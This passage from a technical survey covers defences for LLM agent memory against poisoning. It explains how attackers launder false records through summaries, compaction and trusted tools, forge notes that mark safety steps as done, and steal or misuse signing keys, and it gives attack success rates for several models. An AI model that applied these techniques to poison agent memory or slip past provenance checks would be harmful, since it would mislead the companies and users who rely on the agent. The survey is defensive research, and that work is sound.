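Here w(p, c) is the weight, τ is a threshold chosen by the developer, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The entry therefore takes the worst level among the parents that influenced it strongly. If the supplier's page has level 3 and a weight of 0.9, and τ is 0.3, the signed summary also gets level 3. If the agent later summarises that summary, the new entry gets level 3 too, as long as the weight stays above the threshold. *MemLineage* states as a theorem that distrust reaches the end of any chain in which every link is strong. The theorem follows almost directly from the rule.

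The agent may still read an untrusted entry, but before a sensitive action such as a payment, a separate gate checks the levels of the entries the action is based on. The gate can refuse, ask the user, remove the untrusted text and let the model try again, or replace a single value. For example, if an outside note supplied the recipient of a payment and a trusted bill names the right one, the gate can substitute the recipient from the bill.

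*MemLineage* compares this design with signatures alone in a scripted test:

| Attack | No defence | Signatures alone | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker adds entries without a registered key | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Attacker gets a false record saved by a permitted route | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Agent summarises the attacker's text and saves the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

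No language model took part, and each attack gives the same result every time. The test shows that the rules work as written, but not how often real attacks would succeed. A second scripted test closely matches the supplier case. In one session the agent summarises an outside vendor's document, and in the next it retrieves only the summary. With signatures alone, the summary counted as trusted, had no recorded parents, and led the agent to send an email. MemLineage recorded the document as a parent and blocked the email.

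The attack was weaker against live models, even without a defence. gpt-5.3-codex made the forbidden call in 5 of 20 trials, gpt-5.4-mini in 2 of 10, and gpt-5.2 in none. With MemLineage, no model made the call. The samples are small, though, and the 95 percent interval for gpt-5.4-mini with MemLineage still includes true rates of up to 28 percent.

### When a model has to judge influence

The rule works only if the weights are right. In its simplest setting, which the scripted comparison used, MemLineage gives every parent a weight of 1, so nothing can fall below the threshold. But one web page then makes everything the agent writes from that context untrusted, even a note unrelated to the page.

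A developer can avoid this by having a second language model judge how much each parent influenced the new entry, but the judge may lose track over several rewrites. *MemLineage* tests this with a script that returns falling scores in place of a real judge. The weight of the k-th link is

wₖ = 0.9 · 0.7ᵏ⁻¹,

which gives 0.9, 0.63, 0.441, 0.309 and 0.216 for the first five. With a threshold of 0.3, distrust survives three rewrites but is lost at the fifth. The fifth summary then has no strong parent, and MemLineage treats an entry without strong parents as trusted. The supplier's sentence ends up with the same level as the finance director's.

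A lower threshold is safer because distrust then spreads through weaker links too. In this test, 0.1 was low enough for five rewrites. A developer who chose the threshold by testing a single summary would probably set it too high.

An attacker can also try to persuade the judge that the influence was small, because the judge has to read the attacker's text to score it. The software reduces this risk by passing the text as quoted data and limiting its length, but *MemLineage* reports that some risk remains. In another test, the trusted parents had high weights and the hostile parent had a weight of only 0.2, below the threshold of 0.3, and the attack succeeded. It also succeeded when the agent saved an entry without recording the hostile parent. No threshold can prevent this, because the graph has no link to that parent.

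### Three ways to lose an untrusted origin

Louck objects to any defence that decides what an entry may do from its wording or from such links, because an attacker can influence both. He calls these defences malleable, by analogy with encryption that an outsider can alter without the key. Let D(x) be the authority that a defence D gives to an item x, on a scale from untrusted through agent to trusted. The defence is malleable if an attacker can find an item x and a series of changes t such that

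D(t(x)) > D(x)

without the consent of a trusted party. There are three kinds of change:

- The agent summarises the attacker's text, as in the supplier case. The new text looks harmless and the link to its source may be lost.
- A trusted tool repeats the text. If a trusted translation service translates the supplier's page, software that trusts the tool also trusts its output.
- The attacker creates apparent agreement, for example by putting the same false limit on three websites. A defence that counts matching entries takes this as confirmation.

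Louck's alternative, TMA-NM, fixes an item's authority when the software first receives it, based on the channel it came through. Content from outside can never justify an action, the agent's own notes can inform but not justify one, and words from the user or a trusted tool can justify one. Anything derived from outside content stays untrusted, however harmless it looks, and so does a tool's output if any of its inputs were untrusted. The translated page therefore remains untrusted.

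An outside value can gain authority only if two independent trusted sources, such as a company register and a bank, confirm it, or if the user approves the specific action. The approval works once and covers a specific tool, value, amount and time, so nobody can reuse it for another payment. The software also records each decision in a hash chain.

### What the three theorems establish

Louck supports the design with three theorems about a small model of an agent's memory. The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions, and requires two independent confirmations. It counts as secure if no item from outside ever justifies an important action without those confirmations or a fresh approval from the user. The attacker controls outside content but cannot forge its origin label, break the cryptography or give the user's approval. The central assumption is that the software always labels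 the origin correctly, taking it from an authenticated channel and never from the text.

1. A gate that decides by an item's content, or by a link that an attacker can change through the content, is malleable and can allow a forbidden action.
2. Without labels fixed at the time of writing, the model can reach a forbidden action, so such labels are necessary within the model.
3. A gate that uses these labels and accepts only independent confirmations or fresh approvals is not malleable, and it is secure in all 3,270 states that the model can reach.

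A program called TLC checked these claims by working through every possible sequence of events. For the first claim, it found a three-step sequence in which the attacker's text enters memory, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent acts on it.

The first two theorems are somewhat broader than the check supports. A gate that refuses every action fits the description in the first theorem, since it treats all content alike, yet it never allows a forbidden action. It also needs no origin labels, which contradicts the second theorem if one reads it as covering every possible design. The check does show that the gates in the model fail, and the argument extends to any gate that lets an agent's ordinary notes justify actions.

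The third theorem is true largely by construction because, as Louck points out, the model allows an action only if it meets the security condition. The check is still useful because it rules out indirect routes, such as a paraphrase that changes a label. Louck also used TLC to confirm that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one, and argues by hand that this holds for any number of entries and sessions. There is no full machine-checked proof of that general case yet.

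None of this establishes that a real agent is secure, because the model doesn't include a language model, text or actual tools. Real software may assign the wrong label. For example, a trusted document search might return a supplier's PDF in answer to an employee's question. Because all the inputs came from the employee, the output would be labeled trusted unless the developer had left the search tool off the list of tools whose content the company vouches for.

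Real software must also work out which memory entry supplied a value, such as the account number in a payment. In one set of experiments, Louck's software did this by comparing text, and he concedes that an attacker could evade the comparison by disguising the value. An attacker could also split an account number across several notes and let the model reassemble it.

### How origin labels did in tests

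Louck tested five defences with eight models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Genuine outside requests carried out without confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scores the text's trustworthiness | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Follows links between entries | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Tracks data within one session only | 84% | 68% | 100% |
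| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All five defences allowed every genuine action that had enough trusted confirmations. The last column covers genuine requests supported only by an outside source, for which TMA-NM asks the user first.

Louck also ran his software with Mem0, a widely used memory system that rewrites entries as it saves them. Attacks succeeded in half of the episodes without the defence and in none with it. The agent carried out 95 of 96 genuine actions in both cases.

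The comparison with link-based defences is less conclusive than the table suggests, because Louck tested a simple rule in the style of MemLineage rather than MemLineage itself. The rule trusts an entry if no link to an untrusted source remains, and Louck assumed that summarising removes the link. MemLineage's simplest setting counts everything the agent has just retrieved as a parent of the new entry, so it would normally keep the link. When Louck made his rule also refuse entries whose origin was unclear, laundering through summaries fell from 78 percent to zero. Text repeated by a trusted tool still got through 74 percent of the time, and the stricter rule blocked every genuine action whose origin was unclear.

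Either design can handle summaries if the software, not the model, records what was in the context when the model wrote the entry, so the two designs disagree less about summaries than it first appears. Trusted tools are the stronger part of the objection, because a correct link to a trusted tool doesn't show where the tool got its text.

Independent confirmation can also fail if the attacker controls enough of the sources. When Louck let the attacker control two independent trusted sources, 67 percent of attacks succeeded. Requiring a third confirmation stopped them. His software counted two sources from the same organisation as one.

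### Every summary stays untrusted

*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, modelled on how an operating system controls access to a computer's memory. Each piece of agent memory has a label listing its owner, where the agent may use it, its sources and its authority. A summary gets the lowest authority among its inputs. The model counts as an input with the lowest authority, since hostile text can influence anything it writes. Until the owner approves it, anything the model saves is therefore "Evidence", which the agent may read but not act on.

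The software checks the labels when content enters the context, when the agent saves it to storage or retrieves it, and when the agent calls a tool. In one example, an agent summarises a forged invoice that names a new bank account. Weeks later, the agent tries to pay into that account, but the software traces the account number to the invoice and blocks the payment.

ClawMMU can also withdraw everything derived from a bad source. Each source has a counter that starts at 0, and each summary records the counters of all its sources. If the owner reports the invoice as forged, its counter rises to 1. The summary still records 0, so the software no longer accepts its label when the agent retrieves it. The counters sit outside the saved memory, so restoring an old backup does not undo the withdrawal. According to Hu and colleagues, neither MemLineage nor TMA-NM does this.

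Hu and colleagues have designed ClawMMU but not yet implemented it. They plan to measure how many attacks it stops and how often it would ask the owner for approval.

It would also miss the false spending limit in its usual form. The software checks the values in a tool call, and an order for a 7,000-euro printer contains a product, a price and a supplier, all of which the employee may have chosen. The false limit only leads the model to skip asking the finance director, so it appears nowhere in the order. Hu and colleagues say that the model may still make the wrong decision. Louck's gate has the same gap because it checks whether untrusted memory supplied the payee or another important value. A company could close this gap by making the purchasing tool require either an approval number or the limit itself as a checked value. The software would then reject a limit that came from a supplier's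 page.

### How compaction separates a signature from the text

Agents also summarise during a conversation, when the context is nearly full and the software has a model condense the earlier messages. This step is called compaction. The tag on the finance director's message does not match the condensed text, and a new tag would show only that the summarising step produced it, although the passage combines text from the director, a supplier's page and the model.

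Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, studied how this affects software that limits an agent's actions. Progent, an existing program of this kind, derives a list of permitted actions from the user's latest message. In the researchers' setup, it does this for each new request. But the coding agents Claude Code and Codex inserted the summary as a user message in all 1,108 automatic compactions that the researchers recorded.

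In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. The agent reads a transaction that contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user asked only a question. When the agent's context fills up, the summary of it lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's request and permits only one transfer, the payment to the attacker.

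Across 30 such episodes, the new list of permissions named the attacker's account 16 times. When the researchers put the same summaries in the conversation as a tool's output, the list never named that account.

Stronger models flagged hostile instructions in their summaries, but rarely flagged false data. In another test, a user had told the agent which account to use for rent, and a notice from the attacker stated a different one as fact. The user then asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91 percent of cases with one model and 59 percent with another, while permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed one.

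Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries cannot fully solve this. Let p_L be the probability that the software accepts a value from a genuine record and p_A the probability that it accepts one from the attacker's imitation. If the software sees only text, with no evidence of who wrote it, then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of what the software might read in the two cases. The total variation distance, TV, measures how different they are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely distinguishable). If forged finance notices look just like real ones, the distance is 0, and the software must accept both equally often.

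Their solution gives the agent and the permission software different texts. The agent reads the summary, while the permission software reads the user's original messages:

1. When a message arrives from the user, the software computes a MAC over the text, its origin, the session and a running number.
2. At compaction, a trusted component copies all these messages word for word and computes another MAC over the complete, ordered list.
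3. Before deriving permissions, the software checks every tag and confirms that the numbers run from 1 to the latest without a gap.
4. If a check fails, the agent may not take any action.

The running numbers stop an attacker from repeating an old request or leaving out a cancellation. Under the usual assumptions about MACs, the permission software receives either exactly what the user said or nothing. The guarantee also requires that attackers cannot send text through the user's channel. Text that the user pastes into a message counts as the user's own. No attack succeeded in 40 attacked episodes with this protection, and eight further attacks on the protection itself also failed.

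This does not help when the user's signed instruction refers to a document for the value, as in "pay the amount on the invoice". The instruction contains no amount, so the software has to authenticate the invoice's sender instead.

Long-term memory could use the same split. The software would base its decisions on the director's signed message, and the model would read the summary.

### What these rules cost in useful memories

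The simplest protection against false memories is to keep the agent from recalling anything. *MemLineage* reports a scripted comparison in which such a defence stopped all three attacks but failed all four harmless tasks. MemLineage passed all four tasks, including two in which the agent only answered a question using outside content.

Problems arise when a task mixes trusted and untrusted material, such as a genuine bill and a stranger's note. In another scripted test, a rule that refuses any sensitive action in such a context blocked all 13 legitimate actions. Checking each value separately allowed nine of them and still blocked every value from the attacker. It refused the other four, at least sometimes correctly, because the only evidence for the value came from outside.

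Stricter rules block more legitimate actions. If MemLineage refuses sensitive actions based on entries without recorded parents, an attacker gains nothing by hiding a source. But a reminder that the user dictated has no parents either, so the rule also blocks sensitive actions based on it unless the user confirms it again. In Louck's tests, removing the option of trusted confirmation left attacks at zero but reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 96 to 77 percent.

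For many companies, the main drawback will be how often the agent asks questions. Louck did not measure how often two independent sources exist for a routine action. If they seldom do, employees will face frequent requests for approval and may stop reading them. These requests will mainly concern outside information that should lead to an action, such as a supplier's new bank account. Fraudsters often forge such messages, so asking for confirmation seems worthwhile, but confirming every delivery address would be harder to justify.

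These rules interfere much less with memories that the agent only reads, so it can still remember a supplier's prices or opening hours. For the same reason, they do little to prevent false answers. If an employee asks for the spending limit, the agent may still answer "50,000 euros" from the supplier's page. Louck reports that such misleading answers remained common under every defence he tested, including his own, and suggests showing the source next to the answer.

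## What an attacker with the keys can do

The supplier needs no key to get a false sentence into a signed summary, but an attacker who has the right key can sign "The spending limit is 50,000 euros" directly. The damage depends on the key, because some keys only allow reading the memory and others only allow writing to it.

### What each key allows

The table assumes that the attacker can also write to the storage, since a key alone doesn't let them change what is stored. It also assumes that entries under homomorphic encryption (HE) have no separate tag.

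| Secret or key | Read entries | Forge new entries | Alter existing entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared MAC key | No | Yes, in the name of anyone who uses the key | Yes |
| One writer's private signing key | No | Only in that writer's name | Only that writer's entries |
| Authenticated-encryption key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HE public key | No | Yes | Yes, for example by adding to a number |
| HE evaluation key | No, unless someone decrypts part of the key | By combining existing ciphertexts | Yes, with any computation the scheme allows |
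| HE secret key | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every program that checks a MAC needs the key, so a company with five such programs has five places from which a thief can copy it. The thief can use the copy to make valid tags, so a forged entry shows no sign of the theft. The thief can also give the entry any timestamp.

The authenticated-encryption key is the hardest to protect because the agent's software needs it for every request, so it usually sits on the server that also handles web pages and emails from strangers. If each writer signs its entries with a private key kept on another machine, an attacker who takes over the agent's server could read the memory but could not add an entry that other agents would accept.

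The database and the programs that save entries already hold two of the three HE keys. With CKKS, an approximate scheme, sharing decrypted results can expose the third. But HE keys cannot make signatures, so an attacker with all three still cannot forge a signed entry.

If the software also checks the memory against a Merkle root kept in an outside ledger, the thief needs both a valid tag and a new root that the ledger accepts.

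### Getting a signature without stealing the key

Companies often keep signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and never releases the key. This stops an attacker from copying the key, but not from using it. Suppose an attacker takes over the purchasing agent's server and finds the login the agent uses to call the signing service. The attacker sends "The spending limit is 50,000 euros", and the service returns a valid tag.

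This access is more limited than having a stolen key. It ends when the company cancels the login. The service sets the timestamp from its own clock, so the attacker cannot backdate entries. If the service keeps a log on a separate machine, the company can later list every entry signed during the break-in.

The service can also refuse some requests. For example, it could let the purchasing agent's login sign ordinary notes but not entries whose purpose is "spending limit". To enforce this, the service has to receive the full entry, because it cannot determine the entry's owner, purpose or date from a hash computed by the caller. Even with these rules, an attacker can get the service to sign a false note, such as one saying that the director has approved an order.

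An attacker who can ask the key service to decrypt entries can read the whole memory one entry at a time, without seeing the key. Limiting the number of requests makes this slower and easier to notice.

### Changing the text after the check

An attacker doesn't need the keys to change an entry's text after the software has checked it. The software verifies the 5,000-euro limit, copies the text into the context and sends it to the model. If a malicious plugin in the same program changes the copy to 50,000 before it is sent, the model receives the wrong limit, even though the stored entry and its tag are still valid. Jin and colleagues found such a gap in real agent software when they tested ElephantAgent, and a second check at the point of sending closed it.

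The text is still at risk after it leaves the program. Forough and colleagues point out that a compromised cloud operator can silently change tool outputs on their way to the agent, and retrieved memory may travel over the same connections. They also warn that an enclave around one component does not automatically protect the others. The memory service and the connection between the processor and the graphics chip may be outside the enclave even when the model runs inside it.

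A company can shorten the unprotected path by checking entries in the same component that sends the context, and by encrypting the connection to the model's server. The path could be shorter still if the model's provider checked the company's signatures on arrival. Either way, the company has to trust the last component that handles the readable text, because the model cannot check a signature itself.

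An attacker with this much control may ignore the memory and change the model's finished order from one printer to ten. This is simpler than changing the limit and hoping that the model acts on it. The purchasing system should therefore run on a different machine and check the limit and the approval again before it spends money.

### A false record of finished work

An attacker can also forge an agent's notes on what it has already done. In an attack called FARMA, an authorised but hijacked component, such as a plugin, adds notes to the agent's record of its own reasoning that falsely mark a required safety step as complete. An agent that reads "The finance director has already approved order 17" may place the order without asking. The note contains no command and has a valid signature, and several such notes can support one another.

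SENTINEL, the defence published with FARMA, looks for signs of forgery in the wording of notes, such as certain phrases and claims about large numbers of earlier runs. Rahman and Kim (2026) tested their own version of SENTINEL in an unreviewed preprint, *Proof-of-Execution Memory*. Their version stopped all the obvious forgeries, but gave almost no protection when a language model reworded the notes to avoid the suspicious signs. Genuine records of completed checks use much the same words, so a stricter filter would reject more of those too.

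### A ledger of steps that ran

Rahman and Kim's alternative, Proof-of-Execution Memory (PoEM), ignores the wording. The trusted code that carries out the agent's actions keeps a separate ledger, and adds an event whenever a safety step actually runs. Each event has a tag

mᵢ = HMAC_k(aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ mᵢ₋₁),

where a is the action, x is its subject, s is the number of the step and mᵢ₋₁ is the previous event's tag. Only the trusted code has the key k. For order 17, the check works as follows:

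1. The agent reads its memory and decides to skip the director's approval.
2. Before the order goes out, the trusted code checks every tag in the ledger.
3. It looks for an approval event for order 17.
4. If it finds one, the agent may skip the step. If it finds none, or if a tag is wrong, the code asks the director.

Deleting events or restoring an old ledger does not help this attacker, because a missing event only makes the agent repeat a step. The developer still has to mark where each field ends, as with the tags in *SMSR*. Otherwise, an approval for order 4 at step 17 contains the same bytes as one for order 41 at step 7.

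The tests covered three tasks: adding a medical record after validating its source, answering a question after verifying a claim, and completing a purchase after confirming it with the user. Every attack started from a hijacked component with permission to write. The table shows how often the reworded notes made the agent skip a step it would otherwise have performed. Each defence and model had 300 trials. The last column shows how often the agent could still skip a step it had actually completed.

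| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o | Attacks that succeeded, Llama-3.1-8B | Justified skips kept, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| SENTINEL | 99% | 43% | 67% |
| Detection of unusual entries | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Signatures | 99% | 44% | 100% |
| Always perform the step | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PoEM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Signatures made no difference because the hijacked component was allowed to sign. The comparison used only SMSR's signatures and left out its random selections of entries, which can outvote a single false note.

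PoEM's result of zero follows from its design, because the trusted code overrides the model whenever the ledger has no matching event. Performing the step every time is just as secure and needs no ledger, so PoEM is worth using only where repeating the step is burdensome, such as when it takes up a finance director's time.

Rahman and Kim conclude that stronger models are easier to fool in this way because they understand the hints in a reworded note, but three models from 2024 are weak evidence for that. In a second experiment, an automated attacker wrote the notes, and 77 percent of them fooled GPT-4o, compared with 100 percent for the weaker GPT-4o mini. These rates are rough because the search stopped after ten successes, but they do not show a steady rise with ability.

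The researchers also attacked PoEM directly. They wrote an event into the ledger without the key, relied on a genuine event for a different subject, and claimed that a source was exempt from validation. All three attacks failed, but the first two succeeded against a simpler version that ignored the subject and the tags.

With 1,000 events in the ledger, the check took 1.46 milliseconds, about 0.12 percent of the time for one model call. With 100,000 events it took 150 milliseconds, because the software checked the whole chain each time. Saving the last verified event would avoid most of this work. PoEM also stopped every attack in a test on a real LangChain agent, though the test had only three trials per case.

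### What the ledger cannot check

PoEM protects only the decisions that a developer has connected to it. If a false note leads the agent to take a harmful action outside those decisions, such as emailing the customer list, the ledger is not involved.

It also has no evidence about facts that did not come from an action. "The spending limit is 50,000 euros" does not describe an action. If the agent believes it and wrongly decides that a 7,000-euro printer needs no approval, a gate that requires an approval event for every order will stop the purchase. The same gate will also require approval for a box of pens, which is exempt. A gate that applies only above the limit must get the limit from somewhere other than the agent's memory. Rahman and Kim found no wrongly blocked skips, but they tested only cases in which the step had run.

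An event can also seem to prove more than it does. The formula has no field for the outcome, so a developer must make sure a refused approval does not count as an approval. The subject should include the price and the supplier, or the director's consent to one printer could cover ten. Because old events stay valid indefinitely, Rahman and Kim recommend an expiry date or a repeated check wherever the underlying data can change.

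The PoEM paper acknowledges that its guarantee fails if the attacker gets the ledger's key or can run the genuine action. PoEM handles a hijacked plugin by relying on a smaller piece of trusted code, which needs the same protection as any signing service.

### Dividing the power to sign

Giving each writer a separate key limits the damage from one stolen key, but the software then needs a reliable list of which public key belongs to whom. An attacker who can edit that list can enter a new key under the finance department's name. Separate keys also help little if they are all stored on the same server.

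Threshold signing divides a single key among several machines and requires a minimum number of them to sign. Allen and colleagues mention threshold methods among the cryptographic tools that blockchain developers were early to adopt. A small example shows how two out of three machines can share a key. Take the secret 11, choose the random number 4, and calculate modulo 17:

f(x) = 11 + 4x mod 17.

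The machines receive f(1) = 15, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 6. The first two can together recover the secret by computing 2 · 15 − 2 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17. One share alone reveals nothing about the secret, since for every possible secret exactly one random number would produce that share.

The machines do not need to put the key back together. In some signature schemes, the signature on a message is h^s, where h is calculated from the message and s is the secret key. The first two machines compute h^f(1) and h^f(2) separately, and anyone can combine the results:

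(h^f(1))² / h^f(2) = h^(2f(1) − f(2)) = h^s.

When two machines must both sign, an attacker has to break into both of them. This is harder than breaking into one only if the machines are independent. If they share an administrator password or a software flaw, breaking into the second may take minutes. Each machine must also check requests independently. If both sign whatever the purchasing agent sends, an attacker who controls the agent gets a complete signature without breaking into either machine. One machine could instead sign a new spending limit only after the finance director has confirmed it on a separate device.

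### Erasing old keys and publishing roots

Forward-secure signing prevents a thief who copies the current private key from forging entries dated before that key came into use. The company replaces the private key regularly, for example every night, and erases the old one. It keeps the public keys so the software can still check old entries, and the software accepts each public key only for entries dated when the matching private key was in use.

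The same idea works less well for MACs. A company can calculate each day's key from the previous one with a hash function,

kₜ₊₁ = H(kₜ),

and nobody can run the calculation backwards. But checking a MAC from day 40 requires the key from day 40, so the agent's software would have to keep what it is supposed to erase. Encryption has this problem too, because the agent must still be able to decrypt its old entries. A thief who gets the decryption keys and a copy of the database can read everything in it, however often the company has changed keys.

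AMD's server processors derive keys from a chain of hashes but keep the root secret it starts from, so an attacker who extracts that secret can calculate every key. The processors use these keys to sign reports about the software they are running, with a different key for each firmware version. In simplified form, a processor hashes the root secret 252 times for version 3 and 251 times for version 4, so old, faulty firmware cannot calculate the key of a newer version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root secret from the first generation of processors with this design, which let them sign reports for any version. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. The processor cannot erase its root secret because it needs it at every start. A company that changes keys daily can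 erase its starting key, but an attacker who finds a forgotten backup of it can calculate all the later keys.

Outside witnesses provide evidence that does not depend on the company's keys. Each night, the company sends the current Merkle root to another organisation or a public log, which records it with the date. This works as long as the attacker cannot change the witness's record and someone compares the memory with it.

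### A thief copies the key on day 100

Suppose the company starts using its memory on day 1, and the finance department signs the 5,000-euro limit on day 40. On day 100 a thief copies the signing key and gains write access to the storage. The company finds out on day 130. The table shows what the company can still trust if it knows the day of the theft.

| Arrangement | Entries dated days 1 to 99 | Entries dated days 100 to 130 | Would the company notice deleted old entries? |
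|---|---|---|---|
| One permanent key | In doubt | In doubt | No |
| A new key each day, with old private keys erased | Trustworthy | In doubt | No |
| One permanent key, with a root published each night | Trustworthy if covered by the root from day 99 | In doubt | Yes |

With one permanent key, the thief can sign "The spending limit is 50,000 euros" and date it day 60. The forged entry then looks newer than the genuine limit from day 40. The genuine entries are still in the memory, but their signatures no longer distinguish them from forged ones. A backup made before day 100 might still show which entries are genuine, if the thief could not reach it.

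With daily keys, the key for day 60 no longer exists, so the thief cannot validly sign the false entry for that day. The thief can still delete the genuine limit, but the published root from day 99 reveals the deletion because it covers the missing entry. It also exposes the backdated limit, which it does not cover. If a company publishes roots only once a week, its last reliable one might be from day 95, and it would have to doubt four more days of entries.

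If the memory grows by 40 entries a day, the company has to review 1,240 entries with either of the better arrangements and 5,200 with a single permanent key. The review could be smaller still if the thief broke in only once and the company created each daily key from fresh random numbers, because the stolen key would then work only for day 100. The company would also have to authenticate each new public key with something the thief does not have, such as a key in a separate hardware module. Otherwise, the thief could introduce a key of their own.

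The company may know when it discovered the theft but not when it happened. If its last evidence that the server was clean is from day 80, it cannot safely rely on anything recorded after that, even though the thief arrived on day 100.

The company must also replace the key without losing its rules. If the software rejects everything signed with the stolen key, it rejects the genuine limit too, and the agent may order without a limit. The company should therefore re-sign the trustworthy entries with a new key before the software starts rejecting the old one. It must also look for summaries that the agent wrote after reading a forged entry, because these can carry the false limit forward under the new key.

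### What physical attacks mean for keys in enclaves

Many designs for protected memory keep the keys in an enclave or in a confidential virtual machine, which extends the same protection to a whole virtual server. According to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025), this separates the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it. The processor can also sign an attestation, a report on which program is running. A company's key server can require this report before releasing the key that decrypts the agent's memory.

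Researchers have broken this protection several times since 2025 with small devices placed between the processor and its memory modules. KU Leuven helped develop Battering RAM, an attack on Intel and AMD servers that uses a device costing less than 50 euros. The university lists data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible ways for an attacker to gain access to the hardware. In a related attack, WireTap, researchers obtained a signing key for Intel's attestation reports in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

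*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended this to newer servers with equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars. The processors encrypt their memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext. The researchers used these repetitions to extract an attestation key from an Intel machine whose security status was up to date. They also extracted an application's private key from an enclave, and signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server. A company's key for signing memory entries could be exposed in the same way.

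The most recent of these attacks doesn't require the attacker to start with a secret key. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device that blocks some writes to memory. The processor then reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, as if it were current. This is the same replay problem that the agent's database has, but it occurs inside the machine that is supposed to solve it. The researchers used the device to forge attestation reports on Intel's confidential virtual machines. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the device costs less than 200 dollars, and the attacker needs brief physical access and control of the server's software.

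The manufacturers do not dispute these findings but say that their products were never meant to resist such attacks. Intel considered Battering RAM and WireTap out of scope and did not plan to add them to the public list of vulnerabilities. It added that an integrity mode on some newer processors offers more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept to this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about the later attack. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no countermeasures. Both companies gave a similar answer about DDRop, according to SC Media. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

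A malicious host can also break some enclaves with software alone, without opening the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one such attack, which gives the host access to protected memory. AMD treated this one as a vulnerability and issued firmware updates. In September 2026, XCA's *Mior* presented another software attack on the same AMD technology that lets the host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports.

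An enclave on a rented server still makes theft harder for someone who breaks in over the network. It gives much less protection against the host or a technician with access to the machine. Opal and ElephantAgent lose their guarantees if their enclaves fail. If an attacker extracted the keys of enough machines in ElephantAgent's ledger, they could sign last month's memory as the latest state.

An attacker could buy a server, extract its attestation key, and use the key to sign a report for an unprotected program, without access to any machine that belongs to the company's host. The attacker could then ask the company's key server for the memory key. A key server that checks only whether the report is valid would hand it over.

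The company can prevent this by accepting reports only from particular processors. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that the organisation running a data centre sign a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. The key server compares this identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. A report signed with a key stolen from a processor elsewhere fails, because the manufacturer's certificates tie the key to that processor. The check added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. It relies on the organisation to keep attackers away from its hardware, and Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who already have physical access there.

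A company could also keep its long-term key out of rented enclaves. A hardware module in its own building could approve a new signing key for the enclave each day, and the enclave would erase the old one. Someone who broke into the enclave on day 100 could sign false entries from that day on, but could not rewrite the spending limit recorded on day 40.
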